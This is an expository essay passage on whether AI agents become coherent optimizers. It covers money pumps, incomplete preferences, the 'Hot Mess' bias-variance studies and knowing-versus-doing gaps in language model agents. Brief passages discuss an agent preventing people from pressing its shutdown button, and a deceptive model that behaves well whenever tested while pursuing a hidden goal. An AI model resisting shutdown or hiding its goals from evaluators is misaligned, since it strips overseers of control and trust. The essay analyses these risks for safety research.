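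I think the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its plans. The robot changed because it compared where two plans would leave it. An agent that judged a lap by adding up the improvement from each swap would count three gains and might look for more. Money leaving an agent's account is therefore a loss to the agent only if some part of its optimizer counts it as one. Capable agents probably do count it, since it is hard to plan several steps ahead without comparing where plans end up. The two-step planner already compares the totals for whole routes, while the greedy planner would consider only the next swap.

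### Training and design

Training changes an agent's procedures directly, by strengthening whatever led to good scores and weakening whatever led to bad ones, so it doesn't have to persuade the agent of anything. If someone rewired the Tortoise to conclude Z whenever it accepted A and B, the Tortoise wouldn't first have to accept a premise in favour of the rewiring. So the regress doesn't prevent training from making an agent coherent, even if the agent has no means-end disposition at the start.

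Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes training language models on penalties for incoherence. Each penalty comes from a theorem saying that a set of answers is consistent with some well-defined beliefs or preferences if and only if it passes a certain test. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee, in any outcome, by betting against the model with stakes that add up to at most one dollar. For a coin, this works out as

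L = ½ × |P(heads) + P(tails) − 1|

A model that gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% has a penalty of 0.15, because a bettor who sells it one bet that pays 50 cents on heads and another that pays 50 cents on tails is certain to make 15 cents. The penalty falls to zero if training moves the answers to 50% and 50%, but it is also zero at 99% and 1%, even if the coin is fair.

Andrews proposes a similar test for preferences, based on purchases made on a budget. Suppose a model buys 3 apples and 1 loaf when apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1. Another day, apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and it buys 1 apple and 3 loaves. It spends $7 each day, but on each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $5. Swapping the baskets would have given it the same food for $4 less in total, and no fixed ranking in which more food is better can explain these choices. The usual measure of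 efficiency is 5/7, or about 0.71, so the penalty is about 0.29.

Computing these penalties doesn't require knowing the right answers, because the penalties depend only on whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For the same reason, they can't replace other kinds of training. Andrews says a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and preferences.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes Dutch books as a training objective for language models. Some evidence already suggests that training can make models more coherent even when nobody is aiming for that. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting events correctly and found that its forecasts became harder to exploit. This makes sense, since two contradictory forecasts can't both be accurate.

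Training has the same weakness Omohundro saw in markets, because it removes only the flaws that show up in training or resemble ones that do. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that irrelevant details in a question could increase incoherence tenfold or more. Andrews suggests that a second model could keep generating new choices to expose the first model's incoherence, and that trainers should present the same choice in several wordings. Each new test lets training penalize incoherence in more situations, but it also uses some of the training budget, which could go towards something more useful, such as better knowledge of the world.

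Design avoids the regress in a similar way, because it relies on the designer's means-end disposition. The engineer who adds up minutes, battery and risk removes the delivery robot's circle without the robot having to notice it. However, designers mostly care whether a machine does what they want, and coherence matters to them only as far as it helps with that. Grace imagines an owner who wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent and value red balls more on Tuesdays, but its owner will still want to change it.

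Sometimes designers may want less coherence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that a robot give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over any task. Such a robot prefers finishing its task and obeying to obeying alone, and obeying alone to disobeying. But it would choose obeying alone over a gamble with even a tiny risk of disobeying, however likely the gamble was to let it both finish the task and obey. This violates the continuity axiom, but it doesn't expose the robot to a money pump. The robot would accept some fixed loss to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of disobeying, and its designers might be quite happy with that.

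### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first step of the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that no theorem shows that agents must either act as expected utility maximizers or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Of the theorems people cite, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

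Thornley accepts that circular preferences can lead to dominated strategies, but he doubts that the same kind of argument can support completeness. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. His arguments for the other three assume completeness, so doubts about completeness also apply to them.

Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, which completeness forbids. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what he calls a preferential gap. She will still choose one if she has to, but her choice doesn't show that she prefers it or that she values the two equally.

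A trader can money-pump agents like her. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers her the album in exchange for both, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, in exchange for the album, and she accepts again. She now has the egg she started with but has lost the dollar.

Unlike the man with the pizza, she had no preference for either swap, so she could have refused one without going against anything she wanted. Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she then won't trade the album for the egg alone.

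He argues that this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness and never requires her to act against her preferences. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades are coming, and that she can work out what she would do later. In the proof, he considers how the policy could fail.

1. Suppose she turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B, because she likes B less than A, but she prefers B to C.
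2. By transitivity, she also likes C less than A. Both of the later options are then worse than A.
3. But she could see this coming, so she would not have turned down A in the first place.

The policy wouldn't help the man with the pizza in the same way. After swapping mushroom for pineapple and pineapple for onion, he has given up pineapple, which he prefers to mushroom, so the policy forbids him to go back to mushroom. But he prefers mushroom to onion, so to follow the policy he has to act against that preference.

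### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on Thornley's post replied that the theorems are real and relevant whatever we call them, and that completeness seems a reasonable assumption. The commenter asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without complete preferences. Thornley is interested in such systems partly because he hopes to build one. He wants to design an AI that has no preference between shutting down earlier and later, and so has no reason to spend resources to bring about either.

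John Wentworth and David Lorell give a more detailed reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it.

| Topping | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

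Suppose John and David have mushroom on 40 evenings, when they can swap it only for anchovy, and anchovy on 80 evenings, when they can swap it only for pepperoni. They could agree that John will never use his veto and that David will give up his on half of the evenings, chosen at random. The agreement turns 40 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 40 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, so they eat 40 fewer mushroom pizzas, 40 more pepperoni ones and as much anchovy as before. Each of them gains 40 points. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind can do better by committing in advance to more complete preferences.

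Thornley answers that the loss comes from the veto rule. An agent with gaps could instead reject any series of swaps if another available series would be at least as good by every score and better by one. If it can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it takes the anchovy, ends up with pepperoni, and keeps its gaps. If it can't see ahead, it won't know that it missed the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

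Wentworth objects that an agent may think about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley replies that such an agent can treat a swap as a gamble. For example, if swapping mushroom for anchovy gives the agent a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni later, it can work out what it would do with and without that offer, then compare the gamble with keeping mushroom.

Filling the gaps in an agent's preferences doesn't always help, either. Suppose an agent that can't see ahead has a gap between A and B, and faces one of two equally likely situations. In the first, choosing A means missing an improved A, and in the second, choosing B means missing an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5, so a firm preference for A or B wouldn't change it.

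Wentworth and Lorell's argument works best when something far-sighted shapes a short-sighted agent. They mention designers, evolution and the standard method of training neural networks as things that might do this. Thornley accepts that training may make complete preferences hard to avoid. He mainly disputes the original claim that losses would lead an advanced agent, on reflection, to complete its own preferences. If training does tend to complete an agent's preferences, designers could try to prevent it.

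Petersen turned the idea into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that follows the rule considers whole plans, picks one that is acceptable at the time, and avoids any sequence of actions that would foreseeably leave it worse off.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argues that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete. For example, a robot might have one acceptable plan that ends with someone pressing its shutdown button and another that ends with nobody pressing it. It might pick either one and then stop people from interfering. Petersen replies that picking a plan doesn't create a preference, because the agent might pick differently if it faced the same options again. He agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an AI safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's design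 adds requirements for that purpose.

Even if those requirements work, the gaps may not last. Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps would be indifferent to filling them, since filling them wouldn't make it act in any way it now disprefers. It would have no reason to complete its preferences itself or to resist if someone else did.

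## Whether models learn the target before they learn to pursue it reliably

To make an agent coherent, training has to give it an objective and make it good at pursuing that objective. These may happen at different speeds. A half-trained delivery robot might drive skilfully to the wrong address, or it might head for the right address and keep getting lost.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure dominates as models get larger and tasks get longer. They trained small neural networks to imitate an optimizer, and measured the mistakes of language models on exam questions and programming tasks. As the small networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right target than at reaching it reliably. The results for language models are more mixed, and critics have objected that neither set of results is about coherence.

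### The hot mess theory

The title refers to a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked on the paper. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that it will single-mindedly pursue a goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage themselves. He suggested that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent.

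To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed organisms, well-known people, organizations and machine learning models, 60 in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, the more intelligent the first group considered an entry, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it.

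The survey measures opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein asked them how well an entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function, and also how free it was of "self-undermining behavior". A large company with dozens of aims might do badly on the first question and well on the second. He also pointed out that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because the behaviour of clever animals is harder to understand. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical reply, called the survey neat but argued that the arguments were too weak to support the conclusions.

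### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The 2026 paper adds measurements that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose two delivery robots have to stop on a mark outside a door. We send each out many times and measure where it stops.

| Robot | Where it stops | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 cm past the mark every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
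| Second | 14 cm past the mark half the time, 2 cm short the other half | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

The error is the average squared distance from the mark, and it is the same for both robots. Bias is the distance from the mark to the robot's average stopping place, which is 10 cm for the first robot and 6 cm for the second. Variance is the average squared distance between the robot's stopping places and their own average. The second robot always stops 8 cm from its average, so its variance is 64. The two parts add up to the whole:

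Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. For a set of tasks, it is total variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that makes the same mistake every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

Statisticians usually apply this formula to many separately trained models, but Hägele and colleagues apply it to many runs of one trained model on the same task. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly replace squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They found much the same trends with squared distance.

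They interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance as a failure to pursue any goal consistently. But a poor optimizer can also cause bias, even in the small game where the best route earns 10 points. The greedy planner has the right reward function but earns 2 points every time, so its error is all bias. The coin-tossing planner isn't pursuing anything, yet about three-quarters of its error is bias. It averages 3.75 points, which gives a squared bias of about 39 and a variance of about 13. Its bad games pull the average below 10, and no route earns more than 10 to offset them.

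### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The main experiment on small networks uses a target that a model can miss in any direction, which avoids the coin-tosser's problem. The target is the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a position with four coordinates, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. A has a condition number of 50, so the function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, forming a long, narrow valley.

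A version with two coordinates shows why such valleys make an optimizer hard to imitate. Let f = ½(50u² + v²), which is lowest at (0, 0), and let the optimizer be steepest descent, which always moves in the direction that reduces f fastest. From (0, 1), on the valley floor, it heads straight for the lowest point. From (0.02, 1), it sets off at 45 degrees to the valley, because the slope across the valley there is as steep as the slope along it. An imitator has to be precise because a tiny change in position changes the correct direction so much.

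Hägele and colleagues ran the experiment as follows.

1. They ran steepest descent from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 steps of length 0.005 from each. This gave them about 80 million positions, each paired with the correct next step.
2. They wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits and signs. They then trained transformers of several sizes, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to predict the digits of the step from the digits of the position. During training, a model saw only positions that the real optimizer had reached.
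3. They let each model run on its own outputs. The model predicted a step, a program added the step to the position, and the model predicted the next step from there, 2,048 times in all.
4. They did this from 4,096 starting points and compared the end points with the true minimum. Bias measures how far the average end point was from the minimum, and variance measures how widely the end points were scattered.

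Larger models followed the real optimizer's path for longer and ended up closer to the minimum. As models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so more of the remaining error came from variance. Error-incoherence also rose during each run. It levelled off sooner in the smaller models because they strayed from the path and got stuck, which limited how far their end points could scatter. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to keep up a long series of good steps.

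Variance has a slightly different meaning in this experiment because all of it comes from differences between starting points. The models always output the digit with the highest predicted probability, so a model takes the same path every time it starts from the same place. If a model always stopped too far left when it started from one point and too far right when it started from another, it would count as inconsistent even though it always did the same thing in the same situation.

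The order of learning may also depend on the task. Here the target is a single point, specified by four numbers and the same in every training example, but reaching it takes accurate steps from all over the valley. The order might well be reversed if the target were complicated and the way of reaching it easy. For example, someone buying a drink for a friend can learn to work the vending machine before learning which drink the friend would like.

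The experiment also doesn't show that the models contain a separate objective and optimizer. The networks learned to descend only one function, so we could describe each of them as a bare policy, much like the indifferent planner. Researchers could test whether a network had learned something more general by training it on many functions, specifying a new one in its input, and checking whether it moved toward the new minimum.

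### Wrong goals and bent steering

RobertM makes a related objection in a 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability, not from aiming for a different goal. He concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about advanced systems that might pursue goals of their own.

Sohl-Dickstein replied under the post that he found the distinction confusing, because a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability can cause one. The two cases do look the same statistically, but the distinction still matters. Suppose one robot veers left because its steering is bent, and another turns left because it is heading for something there. Both have the same bias. Straightening the steering would remove the first robot's bias but not the second's, and better steering in general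 would only take the second robot to the wrong place more efficiently.

So the experiment shows that the average end point of larger models gets close to the target quickly, but not that small models start with wrong objectives and larger ones correct them.

Another commenter, David Johnston, thinks the result is still relevant. Many people worry that AI systems will develop powerful general abilities before they reliably acquire the right goals. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would be good at pursuing whatever goal it had. Johnston mentions a game-playing agent that learned to travel to the right instead of pursuing a coin. If the errors of very capable models were mostly variance, that would be evidence against this worry, though he doesn't claim to know how strong it would be. RobertM replies that he expects both bias and variance to fall and has no firm view about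 which will fall faster.

They also disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate from such small models. Sohl-Dickstein points out that researchers have often found regular relationships between size and error in toy models, and that these have held in far larger ones. He trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. But those relationships mostly concern a model's total error. How that error divides into bias and variance depends on the choice of target and starting points as well as on the model, so there is less reason to expect the same division elsewhere.

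### Exam questions and software repairs

The language models Hägele and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025 but are well behind today's models. They were tested on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They were also tested on SWE-Bench, where a model has to fix problems in real software projects and automatic checks called unit tests show whether the repair works. The models attempted each question or repair at least 30 times.

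To interpret the SWE-Bench measure, suppose a model passes a particular unit test in a fraction p of its attempts, and that we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.

- The average score falls short of 1 by 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)².
- The variance is p(1 − p).
- Together they come to 1 − p, which is simply the failure rate.
- Error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that the model would pass if it retried a randomly chosen failure.

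The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher in longer attempts. Hägele and colleagues measured length by the amount of reasoning for questions and by the number of actions for repairs. The pattern held for every model they tested, though to different degrees. On SWE-Bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest with length, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

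Questions that take a lot of reasoning also tend to be hard, so difficulty might explain the result. One commenter under RobertM's post called the result trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes but give no reason to expect more consistent wrongdoing. But harder tasks don't have to produce more variance. If a test is far beyond a model, the model fails every time and the error is all bias. So it is a real finding that the failures on long tasks were more often the kind that another attempt might fix.

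Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the attempts with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence.

Even this doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, short arguments may tend to lead to one answer, while long ones could lead to almost any. A model may also reason for longer when it is about equally likely to give either of two answers. And if longer reasoning caused inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget. It fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget makes models better at catching their own mistakes.

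### Larger models and repeated attempts

The effect of model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Results on GPQA were similar. They repeated the tests on the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and found the same upward tendency on the hardest questions, except for Llama 3 on MMLU.

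An increase in error-incoherence on hard questions may just be a sign of partial progress. If a small model always fails a test and a larger one passes it half the time, error-incoherence on that test rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the larger model is better. The fall on easy questions may happen because, once a model gets nearly everything right, its remaining errors are concentrated in a few questions that it always gets wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would have this effect, because a model that consistently gave the true answer would always be marked wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key contains no mistakes.

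In their original abstract, Hägele and colleagues emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM calls this selective, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He also thinks some of the upward trends in incoherence look like noise. Sohl-Dickstein answers that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the survey and the small networks both show a clear increase. His own summary, more modest than the abstract, is that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent", which seems about right.

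Averaging several attempts makes errors more coherent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. If the second delivery robot averaged four planned stopping places before moving, its variance would fall from 64 to 16 and its error-incoherence from 0.64 to about 0.31. The first robot would gain nothing, because all four of its planned stopping places would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

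Exam answers are easy to average, but actions usually can't be averaged. After an agent deletes a file, for example, it can't repeat the deletion and average the results. It needs a way to notice and correct mistakes as it works, or small errors tend to build up over a long task.

### What the measure has to do with coherence

RobertM's main complaint is about the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used without qualification. Variance between attempts is different from incoherence in the decision-theory sense. The pizza program with circular preferences is incoherent, but it makes the same losing trades every time, so its behaviour has no variance. A model whose probabilities for heads and tails always add up to 130% is also incoherent without varying. Conversely, a robot can rank routes consistently and still choose the worse one 12% of the time.

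One of the researchers conceded the point in a reply under the post, writing that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also mentioned two other things people might mean by coherence that the experiments didn't measure. One is making few errors, and the other is making errors that fit together within a single attempt, as they would if a model followed one wrong plan from beginning to end.

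Hägele and colleagues then revised the paper, which now mostly uses "error-incoherence". They had written in an earlier abstract that the longer models spend reasoning and acting, "the more incoherent they become", and they changed this to "the more incoherent their failures become". The change matters because error-incoherence describes only a model's failures.

*Error-incoherence* may still be too broad a category. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that the category combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

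A nearly perfect model can also have a very high error-incoherence score. RobertM imagines one with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which scores almost exactly 1. Likewise, a model that passes every unit test 99% of the time scores 0.99, while one that fails every test every time scores 0. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as highly coherent. He still thinks RobertM's nearly perfect model would be good news, because any goal it pursued against its training would vary from one attempt to the next.

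Someone else in the comments objected that the best strategy is sometimes random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock is easy to beat, so an ideal player chooses each move a third of the time. If we scored that player against a single correct move, we would measure high variance. This problem would make the measure hard to apply to negotiation, games or creative writing, but it doesn't affect the exam questions, which have fixed answers.

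Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to expect incoherence. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and almost no dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM, quoting an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, replies that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training gets language models to do it. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says this was his point, since developers have to work for every useful property. RobertM also points out in the post that AI companies are working hard on systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this work reduces the total number of errors but doesn't particularly push the remaining ones toward either bias or variance.

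RobertM also says that the paper assumes away deceptive models, which behave well while pursuing a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model's behavior would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something its developers didn't want. That is true if the measurements include the occasions when the model acts on its hidden goal. A model that answered correctly whenever researchers tested it would show no bias in those tests, and any slips would look like ordinary variance.

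In the benchmarks and the small networks, the training objective was also close to what the researchers wanted. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, one from a model's failure to meet its training objective and one from the gap between that objective and the intended one. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't negligible, better training could nearly eliminate the variance and the first part of the bias but leave the second unchanged. They expect such a model to err mostly by consistently pursuing what its developers mistakenly trained it to do.

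## Whether models act on what they represent

A delivery robot that stops at the wrong door may have misread the address, or it may have read the address correctly and still turned the wrong way. The second case is closer to that of Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion that follows from them. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart by counting errors or by dividing errors into bias and variance. They have to measure what a model represents separately from what it then does.

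### Computing a rule and not following it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called a multi-armed bandit. A language model chooses among several coloured buttons in an imaginary room. Each button gives random rewards around its own fixed average, which the model isn't told, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. On each press, it must choose between the button that has given the best rewards so far and others that might give more.

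One well-known solution is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. A common version gives each button the score

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about a button. For an untried button n is 0 and the score is infinite, so the player tries every button before pressing any of them twice.

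Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write down the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, and it did so 87% of the time. But even after correct reasoning, it usually made the greedy choice, which is the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (They put the greedy share at 64% in their introduction and 58% in their results, where only 21% of the actions were the ones the rule required.)

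In one example, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. Then it wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

This differs slightly from Carroll's story, because the Tortoise never denies Z. Gemma wrote down scores that favoured an untried button, then stated a conclusion that contradicted them. In this example at least, the error came between the scores and the conclusion, and the action matched the conclusion. So "knowing" in this experiment means writing down the right numbers.

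Gemma may also have been pursuing something other than the rule. Green had given a larger reward than blue, so a player who cared only about the next reward might well press it again. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, but either way the model wasn't following its instructions.

### Training a model without changing its instructions

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma 2 models on the game. The prompt still told the models to maximize their total reward. After training, both models lost less reward to poor choices. The smaller of the two also explored more, and the share of the ten buttons it tried rose by 12%.

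They got a larger effect by giving the model a 1-point bonus during training each time it pressed a button it hadn't tried before, which raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. This is reward shaping again, since the bonus immediately rewards a press whose benefit may come much later.

In another test, the model had to press every button once at the start of the game. With this change, the 27B model did almost as well as the UCB rule, without any training. It could choose sensibly between the buttons once it had been made to try each one.

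Schmied and colleagues say that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but their evidence is that the trained models explored more and lost less reward. They didn't repeat the test that compared the model's reasoning with its actions. A fixed prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model's internal goal stays fixed. Training may have made the model better at pursuing total reward, or it may have given it a preference for new buttons, especially when new buttons earned a bonus. The simulated bird ate most when it was rewarded mainly for novelty, so the second change can look a lot like the first.

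In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did repeat the test before and after training. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, also dates from 2024. They used questions about scientific papers to train it to draft a plan before acting, then gave it a bandit game with three options. Before training, 41.6% of its correct reasoning led to the correct action, and afterwards 50.3% did. Random presses would be right a third of the time, so neither figure is impressive. The model's main problem was knowing the right action, since its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps before training and 16.5% after. That is worse than guessing, presumably because it often failed to produce usable scores.

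### Tests on newer models

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports tests run in October 2026 on eighteen newer systems. Seventeen pick an action from a list in a single pass, without writing out their reasoning. The other, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, reasons before it answers. Every system received the same 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service, coding and similar tasks. For each situation, Li and colleagues asked what the agent should do next. They also asked separate factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was carrying.

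The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 83% to 94% of situations, so most of their wrong actions would fall in those situations even if misreading did a lot of harm. Between 73% and 85% of their wrong actions fell there and so resembled the Tortoise's failure, in which the facts are accepted but not acted on. Misreading did do harm. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 30% of the situations where it got at least one fact wrong, compared with about 10% of those where it had all the facts right.

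Li and colleagues calculated the best possible play in three simulators and found that many of the actions counted as GPT-6.1's errors were optimal. Among those that followed a correct reading, the share was 34% in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in the third.

The factual questions may also leave out something the decision depends on. Li and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 situations in which four facts settle the correct action. Each situation has a numbered list of four rules, and the agent must apply the first one whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The agent must work out which conditions hold from a record of past events. If it gets all four facts right and still picks the wrong action, it has failed to use what it read.

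| System | Correct from the record | Record plus its own answers | Facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 82.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 100% |

JEV, a commercial system that answers in a single pass, could read the facts almost perfectly and apply the rules perfectly to a list of facts, but it had trouble doing both at once. In half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In most of the rest, it acted on a fact that none of the rules mentioned.

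Li and colleagues fixed this by changing the software around JEV, while keeping the model and its goal the same. Adding JEV's earlier answers to the record raised its accuracy by almost 18 points. When ordinary code applied the rules to those answers, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

Extra lines help JEV but not the Tortoise, because JEV already applies the rules when the facts are in one place. The code instead draws the conclusion for JEV, much as Achilles might give up on the Tortoise and draw the conclusion himself.

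GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from being given its own answers, because most of its errors came from misreading. It had all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Reasoning before answering seems to have removed most of the failure that JEV shows, but it isn't always necessary, since Gemma-4-31B was right 99.1% of the time without it. Some systems therefore have a gap between reading and acting, but we shouldn't expect to find it in every language model.

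The remedy helped much less on the realistic tasks, where even correct answers to the factual questions added at most about 7 points for most systems. Li and colleagues found that giving JEV every fact a planner would need raised its accuracy by 5.3 points in one household simulator. Telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, raised its accuracy by 16.3 points. When JEV had to name the sub-goal itself, it was right only two-thirds of the time.

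In these tasks, JEV has a final goal and the relevant facts but often doesn't derive the intermediate goal that connects them. Michael Smith's collector similarly never forms the desire to buy the Picasso in front of him. Deriving the intermediate goal is part of the optimizer's function, so whoever adds it to the prompt has done some of the planning, as the person who chose the bonus did for the greedy planner.

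### Beliefs, preferences and a mechanism

Okcu, Wang and colleagues also looked inside the model in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b through a grid puzzle 200 times, for a total of 3,194 decisions. The agent has to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal square. It sees the whole grid at every step.

They treated each decision as the result of the agent's beliefs about the current state of the puzzle, its preferences among the states it could move to, and a mechanism that uses both to choose an action. To estimate the beliefs, they trained probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. To estimate the preferences, they applied inverse reinforcement learning to the agent's choices.

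The belief-action gap, R, is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action available under its own beliefs:

R = max over a′ of E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

Here a is the action the agent took, V(a) is the value of the state it leads to, and E is the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks it is probably on one square but may be on another.

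| Action | Value if on the first square (70%) | Value if on the second (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |

If it goes right, R is 0.6. An agent that knew its position could do better still, averaging 4.3 by going up from the first square and right from the second. The extra 1.5 is the loss from uncertainty, which Okcu and colleagues count separately. Only R measures the agent's failure to act on its beliefs.

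They measured R when they forced gpt-oss-20b to answer immediately and again when they let it reason first. With reasoning, average R fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The entropy of the decoded beliefs, which measures how widely they were spread over the possible states, rose from 1.49 to 2.09. By these measures, reasoning brought the model's actions more into line with its beliefs about the grid, even though those beliefs became less certain.

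These numbers depend heavily on the values, which Okcu and colleagues could infer only by assuming a form for the planner. They assume that the agent compares the states one step away and picks better ones more often, like the robot that takes the better route 88% of the time. A state can then get a high value because the agent wants to be there or because it leads to somewhere the agent wants to be. The inferred values may therefore already include planning, like the most helpful potential in the small game, and they aren't a pure objective.

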